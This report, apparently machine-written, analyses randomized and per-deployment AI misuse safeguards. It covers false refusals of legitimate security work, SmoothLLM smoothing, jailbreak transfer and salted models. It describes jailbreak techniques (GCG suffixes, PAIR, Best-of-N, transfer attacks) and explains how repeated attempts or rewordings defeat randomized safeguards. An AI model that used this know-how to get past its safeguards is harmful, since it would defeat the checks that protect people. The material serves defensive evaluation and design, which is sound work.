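# Randomized and per-deployment AI safeguards: their costs in consistency, testing and trust

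## What it means to vary a safeguard

A safeguard is any mechanism that stops an AI model from helping with misuse, such as training that makes the model refuse, a classifier that screens inputs or outputs, or a change to the prompt before the model processes it. Providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic normally put the same safeguards around a model for every customer at the same level of access. A provider could instead vary part of a safeguard, either at random from request to request (a randomized safeguard) or from one customer's deployment to another (a per-deployment safeguard), so that an attacker who finds a way through once cannot use it everywhere. However, a legitimate request may then get an answer in one place and a refusal in another.

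Even without randomness, safeguards can block some legitimate requests by design. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's post about its Claude Fable 5 model, describes the company's classifiers as smaller AI systems that block the model when they detect a harmful task. Anthropic deliberately sets them to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. A wider margin causes more false refusals, which are refusals of legitimate requests.

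### Who sees what

An operator, a business or institution that builds a product on the provider's model, often sits between the provider and the user. The provider can see which classifier fired and where its threshold sits, but the operator sees much less. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, a blocked request returns a successful response with "refusal" as its stop reason. The response usually includes a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and a sentence of explanation, though some refusals have no category. Anthropic tells operators to display the explanation but not to write software that depends on its wording, which may change.

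An operator can also have a refused request sent to a second model. The response names the model that answered, but Anthropic does not publish its default routing for each model. OpenAI has also used rerouting. According to its *Cyber Safety*, security work that automated detection could mistake for an attack may go to GPT-5.2.

When a safeguard blocks a request, the operator decides what the end user sees. Anthropic supplied no refusal message in its documentation for the Claude 4 models and left the wording to the operator. The same block can therefore appear to the user as an apology, an error, or an answer from a weaker model.

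### Why one jailbreak works everywhere

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. In *Locking it down*, an article for the security company Sophos, Vörös compares the reuse of jailbreaks to an old attack on passwords. Websites store passwords in scrambled form. If many sites scramble them the same way, an attacker can compute the scrambled forms of common passwords once (a "rainbow table") and look up matches in every database they steal. The standard remedy is to mix a different random string, called a salt, into each user's password, which makes the table useless. Vörös argues that language models have the same weakness. Many organizations deploy the same few models with little customization, so an attacker can work out a jailbreak in advance and reuse it against every product built on the same model. Vörös proposes a "salted" model, a copy whose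 internal refusal mechanism differs from the original's.

How many harmful requests a jailbreak unlocks is separate from how many products it works on. A universal jailbreak is one method that works across many harmful requests, but it might work in only one deployment, while a narrower jailbreak might work in all of them. The bar for calling a jailbreak universal can be high. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's classifiers, the testers counted a jailbreak as universal only if it consistently drew out highly detailed answers to all of their target questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper reports that nobody had found one after more than 1,700 hours of attempts.

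Anthropic has drafted a scale for the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity, with four axes: the capability an attacker gains, the breadth of tasks, the effort needed to mount an attack, and how easily others can find the technique. None of them measures how many deployments a jailbreak works on. That is reasonable as long as all deployments share a safeguard, since a jailbreak that works on one should work on the rest. Varying the safeguard is meant to reduce that number, but it does not by itself narrow what a universal jailbreak unlocks inside a deployment where it works.

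Two measures express the difference. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that get past a safeguard. The transfer rate is the share of jailbreaks found on one variant (version) of a safeguard that also work on another. If two products use the same model and safeguard, and their operators add nothing of their own, the transfer rate between them is close to 100%.

### One question, two products

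Suppose a scanner flags a published vulnerability in a library that a software firm uses. The firm's security team wants to know whether an attacker could reach the flaw through the firm's own code, and how soon to patch it. This routine defensive work is called vulnerability triage. The team sends the same question, word for word, to an assistant the firm built and to a vendor's code-scanning tool, both of which run on the same model. The assistant answers, but the vendor's tool refuses.

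Whether an attacker could reach a flaw is a borderline question for safeguards. Anthropic classes repairing known vulnerabilities as benign. It classes finding vulnerabilities that other tools can also find as low-risk, but still blocks a large fraction of low-risk requests as a safety margin. It aims to block exploit development outright for Fable 5. The question touches all three categories, so two reasonable variants of a classifier might well classify it differently, even though they would agree about a recipe for ransomware or a request to fix a typo.

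A provider could produce the split in three ways.

With **per-request randomization**, the provider randomly varies the safeguard each time a request arrives. It might pick one of several classifiers, or alter the prompt slightly before the model processes it. The same person can then send the same request twice within a minute and get different answers. Two customers can also get different answers to the same request, but only by chance, so neither is consistently worse off. Attackers can resubmit an identical input too, and the gain they make by doing so is called the repeated-attempt effect.

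Under **per-deployment variation**, the safeguard stays fixed within one deployment but differs between deployments. The vendor's tool always refuses the triage question, while the in-house assistant always answers it. Leaving aside the ordinary randomness described below, the vendor's tool will refuse again if the team resubmits the question. Another customer with the same question may never see a refusal.

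**Rotation** replaces the variant on a schedule, for everyone at once. Two customers who send the same request at the same time face the same safeguard, but a team that sends it on Monday and again on Tuesday, after the variant has changed, may get different answers. A provider could also combine methods by rotating each deployment's variant separately.

In their survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) group several such methods under "moving target defense", a term for defenses that keep changing the system under attack. Their examples include choosing at random among several models for each query and adjusting a model's parameters or internal representations. One drawback they list is that results are difficult to replicate.

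A provider can randomize a safeguard and still treat identical inputs identically by using a fixed seed, which means making the random choice once and reusing it. For example, it could compute the choice from a secret key and the exact text of the request. Users would then gain nothing by resubmitting the same text, but changing even a comma would produce a new random choice.

Some arithmetic shows how the methods distribute the same burden. Let *p* be the share of variants that refuse the triage question, and suppose that the provider assigns variants independently and each variant always decides the same way. Under per-request randomization, the chance that two submissions get different decisions is

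2*p*(1 − *p*).

If a share *p* of a safeguard's variants refuse a given request, and each submission is assigned a variant at random, two submissions of that request get different outcomes with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is 18% when one variant in ten refuses, and it peaks at 50% when half do. The same formula gives the chance that two deployments disagree under per-deployment variation. The average refusal rate is *p* under both schemes, but the refusals are distributed differently. When *p* is one in ten, per-request randomization refuses every customer about a tenth of the time, while per-deployment variation refuses about a tenth of customers every time. Someone with an urgent question would probably prefer per-request randomization. Someone building a product might prefer per-deployment variation, provided they learn whether their deployment refuses.

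### Variation that is already there

The vendor's refusal could occur by chance, even if the provider does not vary its safeguards on purpose. Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, usually choosing each token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how often the model chooses a token other than the most likely one. If a refusal and an answer are both plausible openings, this random choice can decide between them. Microsoft (2025), in an article on its defenses, cites this step as an example of the randomness that makes some defenses "probabilistic", meaning that they lower the chance of an attack without ruling it out.

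Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but the same prompt can still produce different responses. Computers round the intermediate results of a calculation, and the order in which they add numbers affects the rounding. That order can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is processing. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and that choice can change the rest of the response. The flip rate, the share of prompts that receive different decisions when someone runs them more than once, can therefore be above zero for a model with no deliberate randomization.

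Updates are another source of variation. Before Fable 5 returned to service in July 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block a reported jailbreak, and acknowledged that it would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. To a customer, this kind of update looks just like rotation. But unlike rotation, which only has to change the safeguard, an update should improve it.

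Even server load can affect whether the same question gets an answer at different times of day. If an operator relies on a fallback model and that model is overloaded, Anthropic returns the original refusal.

The difference between the two products, however, is most likely deliberate rather than random. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated on October 6, 2026, verified security professionals get relaxed cyber safeguards, and the lowest of its three tiers covers vulnerability triage and validation. Administrators assign access to individual workspaces in the developer console. By default, approval covers only internal work, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products in which customers can prompt the model. The firm's own assistant could therefore run with relaxed safeguards while the vendor's tool could not. Approved users may still have some permitted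 work refused.

OpenAI also varies its safeguards by level of access. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how one model responded at two access levels to the same request, for a working demonstration of a published vulnerability to check that a fix holds. The model refused under default access but complied under access for verified defenders. OpenAI also asks approved organizations to keep the workspace for such work separate from anything that serves customers. In OpenAI's Codex app, approved users can turn on reduced refusals for a request, so one person can choose either treatment.

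Such differences may annoy the security team, but an administrator can look them up and sometimes change them. If the provider had drawn the vendor's variant at random, there would be no setting to inspect. Researchers can separate random choices from background noise when they control the whole system. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which studies whether jailbreaks get past different defenses on the same harmful requests, repeated baseline attacks that involved no random search and got byte-for-byte identical outputs. Differences between its other runs therefore came from the random seeds. Customers of a commercial model cannot run that check because they do not control the provider's hardware or its random choices.

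### The four costs

Deliberate variation adds to the variation that customers already face, which creates four problems. Refusals become unpredictable, so the security team cannot tell beforehand whether a legitimate question will be answered. There are more variants to test, and whoever vouches for the product must either test them all or show that a sample is enough. Findings become harder to reproduce, because a customer who reports a false refusal, or a researcher who reports a jailbreak, may have used a different variant from the one the provider's engineers check. Finally, operators lose trust in a provider when they cannot explain to their own customers why one product answers and another refuses.

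### What providers have disclosed

No major provider appears to have said publicly that it randomizes its misuse safeguards from one deployment to the next. The closest statements concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model is processing. In *Apply tags to user input to filter content*, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, tells operators to use a tag to mark the part of a prompt that its filters should check, and to put a new random string in that tag on every request. If the tag never changed, a malicious user could close it and add text outside it, which the filters would not check. AWS's *Best practices to avoid prompt injection attacks* likewise recommends "salted" tags around instructions. Microsoft describes a technique that puts randomized markers around untrusted documents.

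Providers recommend or use these kinds of per-request randomization, but they are only partly comparable to the safeguards this report covers. The random string makes the prompt's format hard to guess, but it isn't meant to change which requests the model refuses, so a legitimate user should have no reason to notice it. Microsoft also says that it prefers deterministic defenses where possible, because they can guarantee that a particular attack fails.

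The apparent lack of public statements about randomizing safeguards by deployment is only weak evidence that no provider does it. A provider that did might not want attackers to know, and a thorough check of each provider's documentation could still turn up a statement. For now, the evidence on the drawbacks and benefits of such variation is indirect. It comes from experimental defenses, from ordinary models whose refusals already change between runs, and from older kinds of software whose makers vary each copy on purpose.

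## Random noise on every request: smoothing defenses and repeated attempts

Per-request randomization has a longer history in image recognition than in chatbots. An image classifier assigns a label, such as "truck" or "frog", to a picture. An attacker can often make it choose the wrong label by changing the pixels in ways a person would not notice. Randomized smoothing, a defense that Cohen and colleagues published in 2019, makes these attacks less reliable. The defender makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies every copy, and returns the label with the most votes. If the vote is too close, the defender can decline to return a label.

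The vote also allows a mathematical guarantee, which researchers call a certificate. Two almost identical pictures produce almost identical collections of noisy copies, so their vote shares can differ only slightly. If one label wins by a wide enough margin, no sufficiently small change to the picture can overturn the result.

### Noisy copies of a prompt

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, applied the same idea to jailbreaks. They mainly targeted adversarial suffixes, strings of apparent gibberish that an attacker adds to a harmful request. An attack program called GCG searches for these strings using the model's internal calculations, and by default it needs about 256,000 queries to produce one. Robey and colleagues found that randomly changing a tenth of the characters could cut the suffixes' success rate to below 1%.

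SmoothLLM makes *N* copies of the incoming prompt and randomly changes a set percentage of the characters in each copy. The model answers every copy, and a separate judge program labels each response as a jailbreak or not. If more than half of the responses are jailbreaks, SmoothLLM returns one of them. Otherwise, including in a tie, it returns a response that was not labeled a jailbreak. SmoothLLM needs no retraining and no access to the model's internals.

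Let α be the chance that the model does not produce a jailbreak on one altered copy. SmoothLLM stops the attack if at least half of the *N* copies turn out that way, which happens with probability

Σ C(*N*, *t*) α^*t* (1 − α)^(*N* − *t*), summed over *t* from *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*,

where C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. With α at 80% and ten copies, the result is 99.4%. An attack that succeeds on one altered copy in five therefore wins the vote only about six times in a thousand.

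To get a certificate from this formula, Robey and colleagues assume that a suffix fails once at least *k* of its characters have changed. They can then calculate α from the chance that enough of the random changes land in the suffix. The certificate does not cover a jailbreak that still works after a few of its characters have changed.

In the 2023 experiments, GCG suffixes succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, both undefended open models. With more than six copies and random character replacement, SmoothLLM brought both rates below 1%. It did less well against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model writes and revises fluent jailbreaks. SmoothLLM roughly halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, but cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

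The noise also made the models worse at ordinary tasks. With 5% of the characters altered and 20 copies per question, Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%, and Vicuna's fell from 77.4% to 71.9%. Heavier noise caused larger losses. Robey and colleagues also tried a variant that can return the model's answer to the unaltered prompt, and it matched the undefended models on a test of instruction-following.

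### Later tests of SmoothLLM

Later researchers found larger losses. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) retested SmoothLLM and compared it with their own method. They measured accuracy on 541 instructions whose requirements a program can check, such as writing only in lowercase. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without a defense, then with SmoothLLM.

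| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Instruction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 95.2% → 8.6% | 98% → 52% | 38.1% → 19.8% |
| Llama 2 | 49.4% → 0.8% | 12% → 6% | 36.6% → 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 19.4% → 12.0% | 32% → 24% | 61.6% → 31.3% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | not tested | 56% → 34% | 63.2% → 44.0% |

The three open models lost about half of their accuracy. In one example, the prompt asked for a letter to a friend in all lowercase, but after random changes to the prompt, Vicuna used ordinary capitals. PAIR's success rate rose a little further, to 60% on Vicuna and 40% on GPT-3.5, when it attacked the defended models directly instead of reusing prompts it had found on undefended ones. These figures come from researchers with a rival method, who have a reason to make SmoothLLM look bad, and the accuracy loss depends on the settings, so they don't settle how much accuracy SmoothLLM has to lose.

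Some successors replace the typos with rewording. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposed SemanticSmooth, which paraphrases, summarizes or rewrites each copy in other ways while trying to preserve its meaning. Lin and colleagues add noise, then rewrite the result. On Vicuna, instruction accuracy was 38.1% with no defense, 35.4% with the best version of SemanticSmooth and 36.7% with Lin and colleagues' method. Rewriting thus seems to avoid most of the damage to ordinary work. When PAIR attacked the defended Vicuna directly, it still succeeded 28% of the time against SemanticSmooth and 22% of the time against Lin and colleagues' method.

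In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested the defenses on jailbreaks that contain no gibberish. They ran 100 prompts from public sources, many of them role-play scenarios, on six newer open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Without a defense, four models refused every prompt, and the average attack success rate across all six was 13.33%. SmoothLLM raised the average to 15.17%. The rate rose from 24% to 38% on Microsoft's Phi-4 and fell from 56% to 49% on IBM's Granite 4.1, though the fall could easily be chance.

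The certificate's assumption fails for these prompts because a role-play scenario means the same thing after a few typos, so the attack doesn't depend on any small set of characters. Pratap and colleagues hypothesize that the noise may also disturb the wording that the model learned to refuse, which would explain the result for Phi-4. However, the increase is based on only 100 prompts and is one of 30 comparisons, for which they made no statistical correction. The prompts were also not adapted to the defenses, so a determined attacker might succeed more often.

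None of these results gives a rate of false refusals. Pratap and colleagues did not test legitimate requests. Lin and colleagues write that SmoothLLM tends to refuse harmless prompts, but their accuracy scores do not separate refusals from answers that missed an instruction. The effect on legitimate users therefore has to be calculated.

### What voting does to a borderline request

Suppose the model refuses the vulnerability triage question from the two products above on 40% of noisy copies. With one copy per request, the user gets a refusal 40% of the time. With more copies, the majority usually favors an answer, so refusals become rarer.

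| Copies per request | Refusals needed to refuse | Refusal rate | Chance that two submissions get different decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 48% |
| 10 | 6 | about 17% | about 28% |
| 100 | 51 | about 2% | about 3% |

When there are only a few copies, it matters how the voting rule handles ties. In the table, a five-to-five tie counts as an answer. Under SmoothLLM's rule, it would count as a refusal, and ten copies would refuse the question about 37% of the time, which is hardly better than one copy. Eleven copies cannot tie, and they would refuse about 25% of the time.

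The judge's criterion matters even more, because voting makes refusals more consistent only if the copies vote on whether to refuse. For GCG attacks, Robey and colleagues used a judge that searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so a harmless answer and a refusal count as opposite votes. For PAIR, they used a classifier that looks for harmful content, and it counts both as safe. Under the published rule, SmoothLLM then picks at random among the safe responses, so the user would get a refusal 40% of the time no matter how many copies the provider ran.

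Voting also favors whichever decision the model makes on most copies, so it does not correct a model that is usually wrong about a prompt. If the model refuses a legitimate question on 60% of copies, a vote among ten (with six refusals needed) refuses it about 63% of the time, and a vote among a hundred about 97% of the time. Voting likewise makes a jailbreak that gets through on 60% of copies more likely to succeed.

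The extra consistency takes more computation. Lin and colleagues timed their own method and found that a request took 0.7 seconds without smoothing, 1.6 seconds with two copies and 7.7 seconds with ten. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defenses, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) list SmoothLLM among the defenses that need several rounds of inference for each prompt, which they note can multiply costs and slow responses.

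A provider that ran a hundred copies of each request would get a safeguard that behaves almost like a fixed one. The security team could rely on getting the same answer tomorrow, but the safeguard would lose most of its unpredictability. A jailbreak that usually wins the vote would work for nearly everyone who reused it, much as it would against an ordinary safeguard.

### Trying again until it works

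With fewer copies the decisions stay random, and an attacker can exploit that by submitting the same input again and again, without improving the attack. The attacker only needs to see the decision each time. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "Nag Factor", after research on children who keep asking their parents for something until they get it.

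Let *p* be the chance that a randomized safeguard decides correctly on a given input. If every try uses fresh, independent randomness, the safeguard decides correctly *N* times in a row with probability *p*^*N*, and the attacker gets through at least once with probability

1 − *p*^*N*.

If a safeguard stops a jailbreak 98% of the time, an attacker has a 2% chance of succeeding on the first try. The chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 35th try and reaches about 87% after 100. The ten-copy vote described earlier, which let an attack through 0.6% of the time, would have about a 47% chance of failing at least once in 100 tries.

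This calculation depends on repeated attempts being easy and carrying little risk. A provider can easily spot a hundred identical harmful requests from one account and close the account. That threat is less of a deterrent to an attacker who has many accounts or needs only one dangerous answer.

A fixed seed removes this gain, because an input that is blocked once is blocked every time. Lucas and colleagues conclude that a randomized classifier is always at least as vulnerable to a persistent attacker as its fixed-seed counterpart. This holds on average across seeds, but not for every input. If the chosen seed lets a particular jailbreak through, the fixed version fails on every attempt, while the random version might have stopped it.

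If 1,000 jailbreak prompts each have a 2% chance of getting past the safeguard, then with a fixed seed about 20 of them work every time, and the rest always fail unless someone changes them. With fresh randomness on each request and 100 tries per prompt, about 867 work at least once.

### The image experiments

Lucas and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. For every test picture, they ran a classifier on 100,000 noisy copies. They shuffled the labels into groups and treated the most common label in each group as one decision by randomized smoothing. Groups of 100, the size Cohen and colleagues used, gave 1,000 decisions per picture, from which Lucas and colleagues calculated how often the defense would be wrong. In the fixed-seed version, every decision used the same noise, so each picture was either always classified correctly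 or always misclassified.

The random version's accuracy fell as the number of tries grew, while the fixed version's stayed level. Voting over more copies slowed the decline, but it still occurred at every group size, including 100.

In a second set of experiments, Lucas and colleagues tested whether removing the randomness would weaken the defenses in other ways. They attacked random and fixed-seed versions of three defenses with white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the inside of the classifier and can calculate which changes to a picture will mislead it. They measured robust accuracy, the share of pictures that the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

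For randomized smoothing, the two versions performed the same once each decision used about five noisy copies. They also performed nearly the same for the second defense, which adds noise to an image and then adjusts it to look more like the model's training images. The third, DiffPure, adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators. Its robust accuracy was 67% with one fixed seed, 83% when alternating between two seeds, and 88% in the original random version. Alternating among three seeds was enough to match the original.

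Lucas and colleagues take this as evidence that most of DiffPure's strength comes from removing the noise rather than from the randomness. That seems right, but using a single seed weakened the defense more than their general conclusion suggests. The attack then succeeded on 33% of the pictures, nearly three times the 12% in the random version. Some variation clearly helped, though the defense needed very little. A small set of seeds also limits the repeated-attempt effect, because an attacker who resubmits the same input runs out of new treatments after two or three tries.

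The results carry over to language models only in part. The repeated-attempt calculation assumes only a fresh random choice on each try, so it applies to prompts as well as images. The finding that fixed seeds do little harm comes from small images and attackers with full knowledge of the classifier (the white-box setting). People who attack a commercial model usually see only its responses, and Lucas and colleagues limit their advice against randomness to white-box defenses.

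### What a fixed seed does for users and attackers

If the provider computes the seed from a secret key and the text of the prompt, an attacker can still get new random choices by rewording the prompt. The repeated-attempt calculation then applies to rewordings instead of repetitions. The provider could block the simplest changes by ignoring spacing and punctuation when it computes the seed, but it could not do the same for every possible paraphrase.

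Attackers already use programs that submit many randomly altered versions of a harmful prompt until one works, an attack called Best-of-N. In Xu and colleagues' tests, it succeeded 42.5% of the time on GPT-3.5 but 3.5% to 4.5% of the time on o1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Because the attacker supplies the randomness, the attack can work even if the safeguard has none. The alterations also resemble the typos that SmoothLLM adds to protect the model.

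Legitimate users can try again too. If the security team's triage question has an independent 40% chance of refusal on each try, the team has about a 94% chance of getting an answer within three tries. With a fixed seed, an unlucky team gets a refusal every time it sends the question and has to guess which change of wording will help. A person may not mind clicking "retry", which already helps when an ordinary model's refusals vary between runs. A vendor whose software sends thousands of requests would have to pay for the retries, and they would look much like an attack.

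Retrying helps ordinary users much more than it helps attackers. Someone whose request is refused 40% of the time usually needs only one or two retries, while an attacker with a 2% chance of success needs 50 tries on average. A provider could therefore make a few fresh random choices for the same prompt and reuse one of those after that. With a limit of three, the attacker's chance with one prompt rises only from 2% to about 6%. The provider would still have to deal with attackers who reword the prompt to get new random choices.

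### Why randomness makes a safeguard harder to evaluate

A tester who tries a jailbreak once and gets a refusal learns little about a randomized safeguard. If the jailbreak works 2% of the time, the tester needs 149 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Testing 1,000 such prompts would take 149,000 requests, and ten times as many calls to the model if the safeguard ran ten copies of each request. One try per prompt would be enough if the safeguard were fixed and the model always gave the same output for the same prompt.

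Randomness can also make a weak defense look strong. Automated attacks on image classifiers usually change a picture in small steps, calculating at each step which change will help most. Random noise disrupts this calculation, so the attack may fail even when the classifier is easy to fool. Lucas and colleagues describe a 2018 defense that randomly transformed each picture. Its developers credited the randomness with making the classifier much more robust, but later researchers got past it by building the same transformations into their attack. An evaluator often has to design a separate attack like this for each kind of randomness.

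A deterministic defense allows a simpler check. Lucas and colleagues test a regular grid of points across a small slice of the possible changes to a picture. If the grid finds weaknesses that the step-by-step attack misses, the defense is probably hiding them. On a deterministic defense that other researchers had already broken, a single run of the step-by-step attack found 63% of the vulnerable pictures that any method found, while the grid found 95%. The same attack found 92% on an undefended classifier, so the defense had made the weaknesses harder to find without removing them.

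A further problem with language models is that someone has to decide whether a response counts as a jailbreak. When Robey and colleagues altered a fifth of the characters, the models often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words. Some of the judges counted that reply as a successful attack because it was not a refusal. Judging errors therefore accounted for part of the attack success rate measured at high noise levels.

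Lucas and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a randomized defense also evaluate a deterministic version. The provider of a commercial safeguard could let trusted testers fix the random seed. The testers could then reproduce a failure exactly, although they would still have to estimate how often it occurs in the randomized version that customers use.

### When attackers have to search

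The main argument for randomness is that it makes trial and error less useful to attackers. Yang and Chen (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, point out that malware authors upload their programs to public scanning sites and keep modifying them until the scanners stop detecting them. Spammers can do the same with a filter. If the filter never changes, they can reliably learn from each test whether their latest change helped.

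Yang and Chen propose a filter that contains many decision trees, simple models that sort messages by a series of yes-or-no questions, and uses a random selection of them for each message. The trees in an ordinary collection tend to rely on the same features. In one set of 100 trees for spam detection, 9 of the 57 features appeared in at least 80 trees, so a spammer could concentrate on those. Yang and Chen train the trees to use the features more evenly, and report that their approach improved robustness on both spam and intrusion-detection data.

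A small example in their paper shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of randomness. A spammer has to change one feature of a message to fool a single tree, two to fool a majority of three trees, and three when the filter picks two trees at random and both must accept the message. The third change is necessary because both trees must agree, so a filter that always used the same two trees would require it too. Either filter would probably block more legitimate mail. The random selection adds only the spammer's uncertainty about which trees will examine the message.

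That uncertainty can slow down an attacker who is trying to improve a jailbreak. Suppose one wording works 2% of the time and another 4%. By the usual statistical standards, the attacker would need more than 1,000 tries of each to tell reliably which is better. But an attacker who already has the 2% wording can resubmit it and will succeed after 50 tries on average. Random noise therefore gives the most protection before the attacker has found anything that works even occasionally.

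Randomization also makes a working jailbreak harder to use repeatedly. Someone who wants help with a long cyberattack may need 30 successful answers. With a reliable jailbreak against a fixed safeguard, that takes 30 requests. If randomization lowers the success rate to 2%, it takes about 1,500, which gives the provider many more chances to notice. Whether randomization is useful therefore depends on how many answers the attacker needs and how well the provider monitors failed attempts.

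### Random separators

Polymorphic prompts, which researchers proposed in 2025 as a defense against prompt injection, randomize the layout of a prompt rather than the decision whether to answer it. They work much like the random tags AWS recommends. For each request, the application puts different separators around the untrusted text, such as an email it must summarize, so an attacker cannot know the end marker in advance.

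Repeated attempts help the attacker here only if the separators are easy to guess. If an application picks from a list of 100, the attacker has a 1% chance of matching the separator with each email and about a 63% chance of matching it at least once in 100 emails. A random string of 16 letters and digits has about 8 × 10^24 possible values, so even millions of attempts would almost certainly fail to match it. The attacker might still find an injection that works without a matching separator.

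As with the AWS tags, legitimate users should rarely notice a new separator, which, unlike smoothing, leaves their own text intact. But language models can respond differently to small changes in a prompt, so a new separator might occasionally make a model refuse a borderline request it would otherwise have answered. A provider could check for this by sending the same legitimate requests with many different separators and comparing the refusal rates.

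## Different model copies for different customers

A provider can also vary the model by giving each customer a slightly different copy. Because this variation is per-deployment, an attacker gains little by resubmitting a jailbreak that has failed. The protection depends on how often jailbreaks that work on the attacker's copy also work on other customers' copies.

### Salting a model's refusals

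At the 2025 meeting of CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in security, Vörös presented the salted model described earlier. The method builds on a finding in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024).

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi and colleagues found that refusals depend largely on a single direction in that space. To find it, a researcher compares the model's average activations on two sets of prompts:

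*r* = (average on harmful prompts) − (average on harmless prompts).

This gives one candidate direction for each layer and position in the text. Vörös kept the candidate that most affected refusals in a separate set of prompts. Activations from harmful prompts normally point along *r*, while those from harmless prompts point away from it. When an attacker adds a GCG suffix to a harmful prompt, its activations move toward those of harmless prompts.

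Salting is a short round of extra training that minimizes the sum of two terms:

total loss = ordinary training loss + penalty for alignment with *r* on harmful prompts.

The ordinary loss trains the model to reproduce the responses in its training data, including refusals. The penalty depends on cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions match, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Vörös applied the penalty only to layers 16 to 20, where refusals aligned most closely with *r*. Together, the loss and the penalty train the model to keep refusing harmful requests, but with different internal activations.

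Vörös collected 300 GCG jailbreaks that worked on each of two unmodified open models, Llama 2 and Vicuna. After salting, 2.75% still worked on Llama 2 and 1.35% on Vicuna. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training without the penalty) and changes to the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) left about 40% to 60% working on Llama 2. The ordinary fine-tuning used the same data as the salting, so the penalty probably caused most of salting's further reduction. However, the harmful prompts in the training data and the jailbreaks in the test came from the same collection, AdvBench, so both kinds of training may look more effective than they would be on unfamiliar requests.

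### Would two salted copies protect each other?

Unlike a password salt, the penalty Vörös describes has no random component. It pushes the model away from *r* but doesn't specify a new direction, so two copies trained this way could end up refusing in much the same way. Vörös suggests that salting may in effect reverse the refusal direction, so that the old suffixes push the model toward refusing. If that happened in every copy, a jailbreak computed on one salted copy would probably work on the rest.

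A provider could try to avoid this by choosing a new random direction for each customer. There would be many distinct directions to choose from, because Llama 2's activations have 4,096 dimensions and two random directions in a space that large are almost perpendicular, typically with a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. But the model would also have to learn to refuse equally reliably along each direction, which Vörös did not test.

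The 2.75% is a transfer rate from the original model to a salted copy. An attacker who is also a customer would start from a salted copy, but Vörös reports no transfer tests between two salted copies. Vörös also reports no attacks designed against a salted copy, and leaves other kinds of jailbreak to future work.

The evaluation also doesn't measure false refusals. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, stayed at about 46.8% for Llama 2 and 49.2% for Vicuna. But exam questions rarely trigger refusals, so a salted copy could start refusing the vulnerability triage question without any drop in its MMLU score.

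MMLU can also understate how much ability a model loses when its refusal direction is changed. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edited models to hide the refusal direction from people who download a model and try to strip out its refusals. On Google's Gemma 2, the edit lowered the MMLU score from 74.1% to 69.3%, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 56.2% to 33.6%. The losses on Llama 3 were small on both tests. Truong's edit differs from salting, so the Gemma result doesn't show that salting harms a model's math.

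### Ordinary customization does not stop transfer

Many operators already run different copies because they fine-tune an open model for their own products. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this protects them from an attacker who has the original model but cannot query the product. They fine-tuned eight open models on five datasets each, covering general instructions, coding and math. They then tried to transfer jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests from the original models to the fine-tuned copies.

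GCG jailbreak prompts computed on the original model worked on both the original and the fine-tuned version 9% to 40% of the time, depending on the model. An attack that Tan and colleagues designed for transfer worked 63% to 89% of the time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train models on people's preferences, lowered that attack's success rate by 5 to 13 percentage points. Compressing the model or watermarking its output made little difference. Jailbreaks computed on an original model unrelated to the target still often worked more than 60% of the time.

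These rates are not directly comparable with Vörös's because Tan and colleagues divide by all the prompts they tried, while Vörös counts only jailbreaks that already worked on the original. For Llama 2, Tan and colleagues' GCG rate was 24.4%. If GCG worked on the original about half the time, as it did in the SmoothLLM tests, then about half of the working jailbreaks transferred, which would agree with the 40% to 60% that Vörös found after ordinary fine-tuning and prompt changes. Vörös suggests that jailbreaks transferred because ordinary fine-tuning left the refusal direction almost unchanged.

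Tan and colleagues also tested a defense closer to a password salt. Before fine-tuning, the operator uses a random secret key to reorder and rescale the model's internal parameters without changing its output. The new attack then succeeded much less often on the fine-tuned models.

| Original model | No defense | Secret key |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 69.6% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.8% | 28.0% |
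| DeepSeek 7B | 89.0% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 67.2% | 23.4% |

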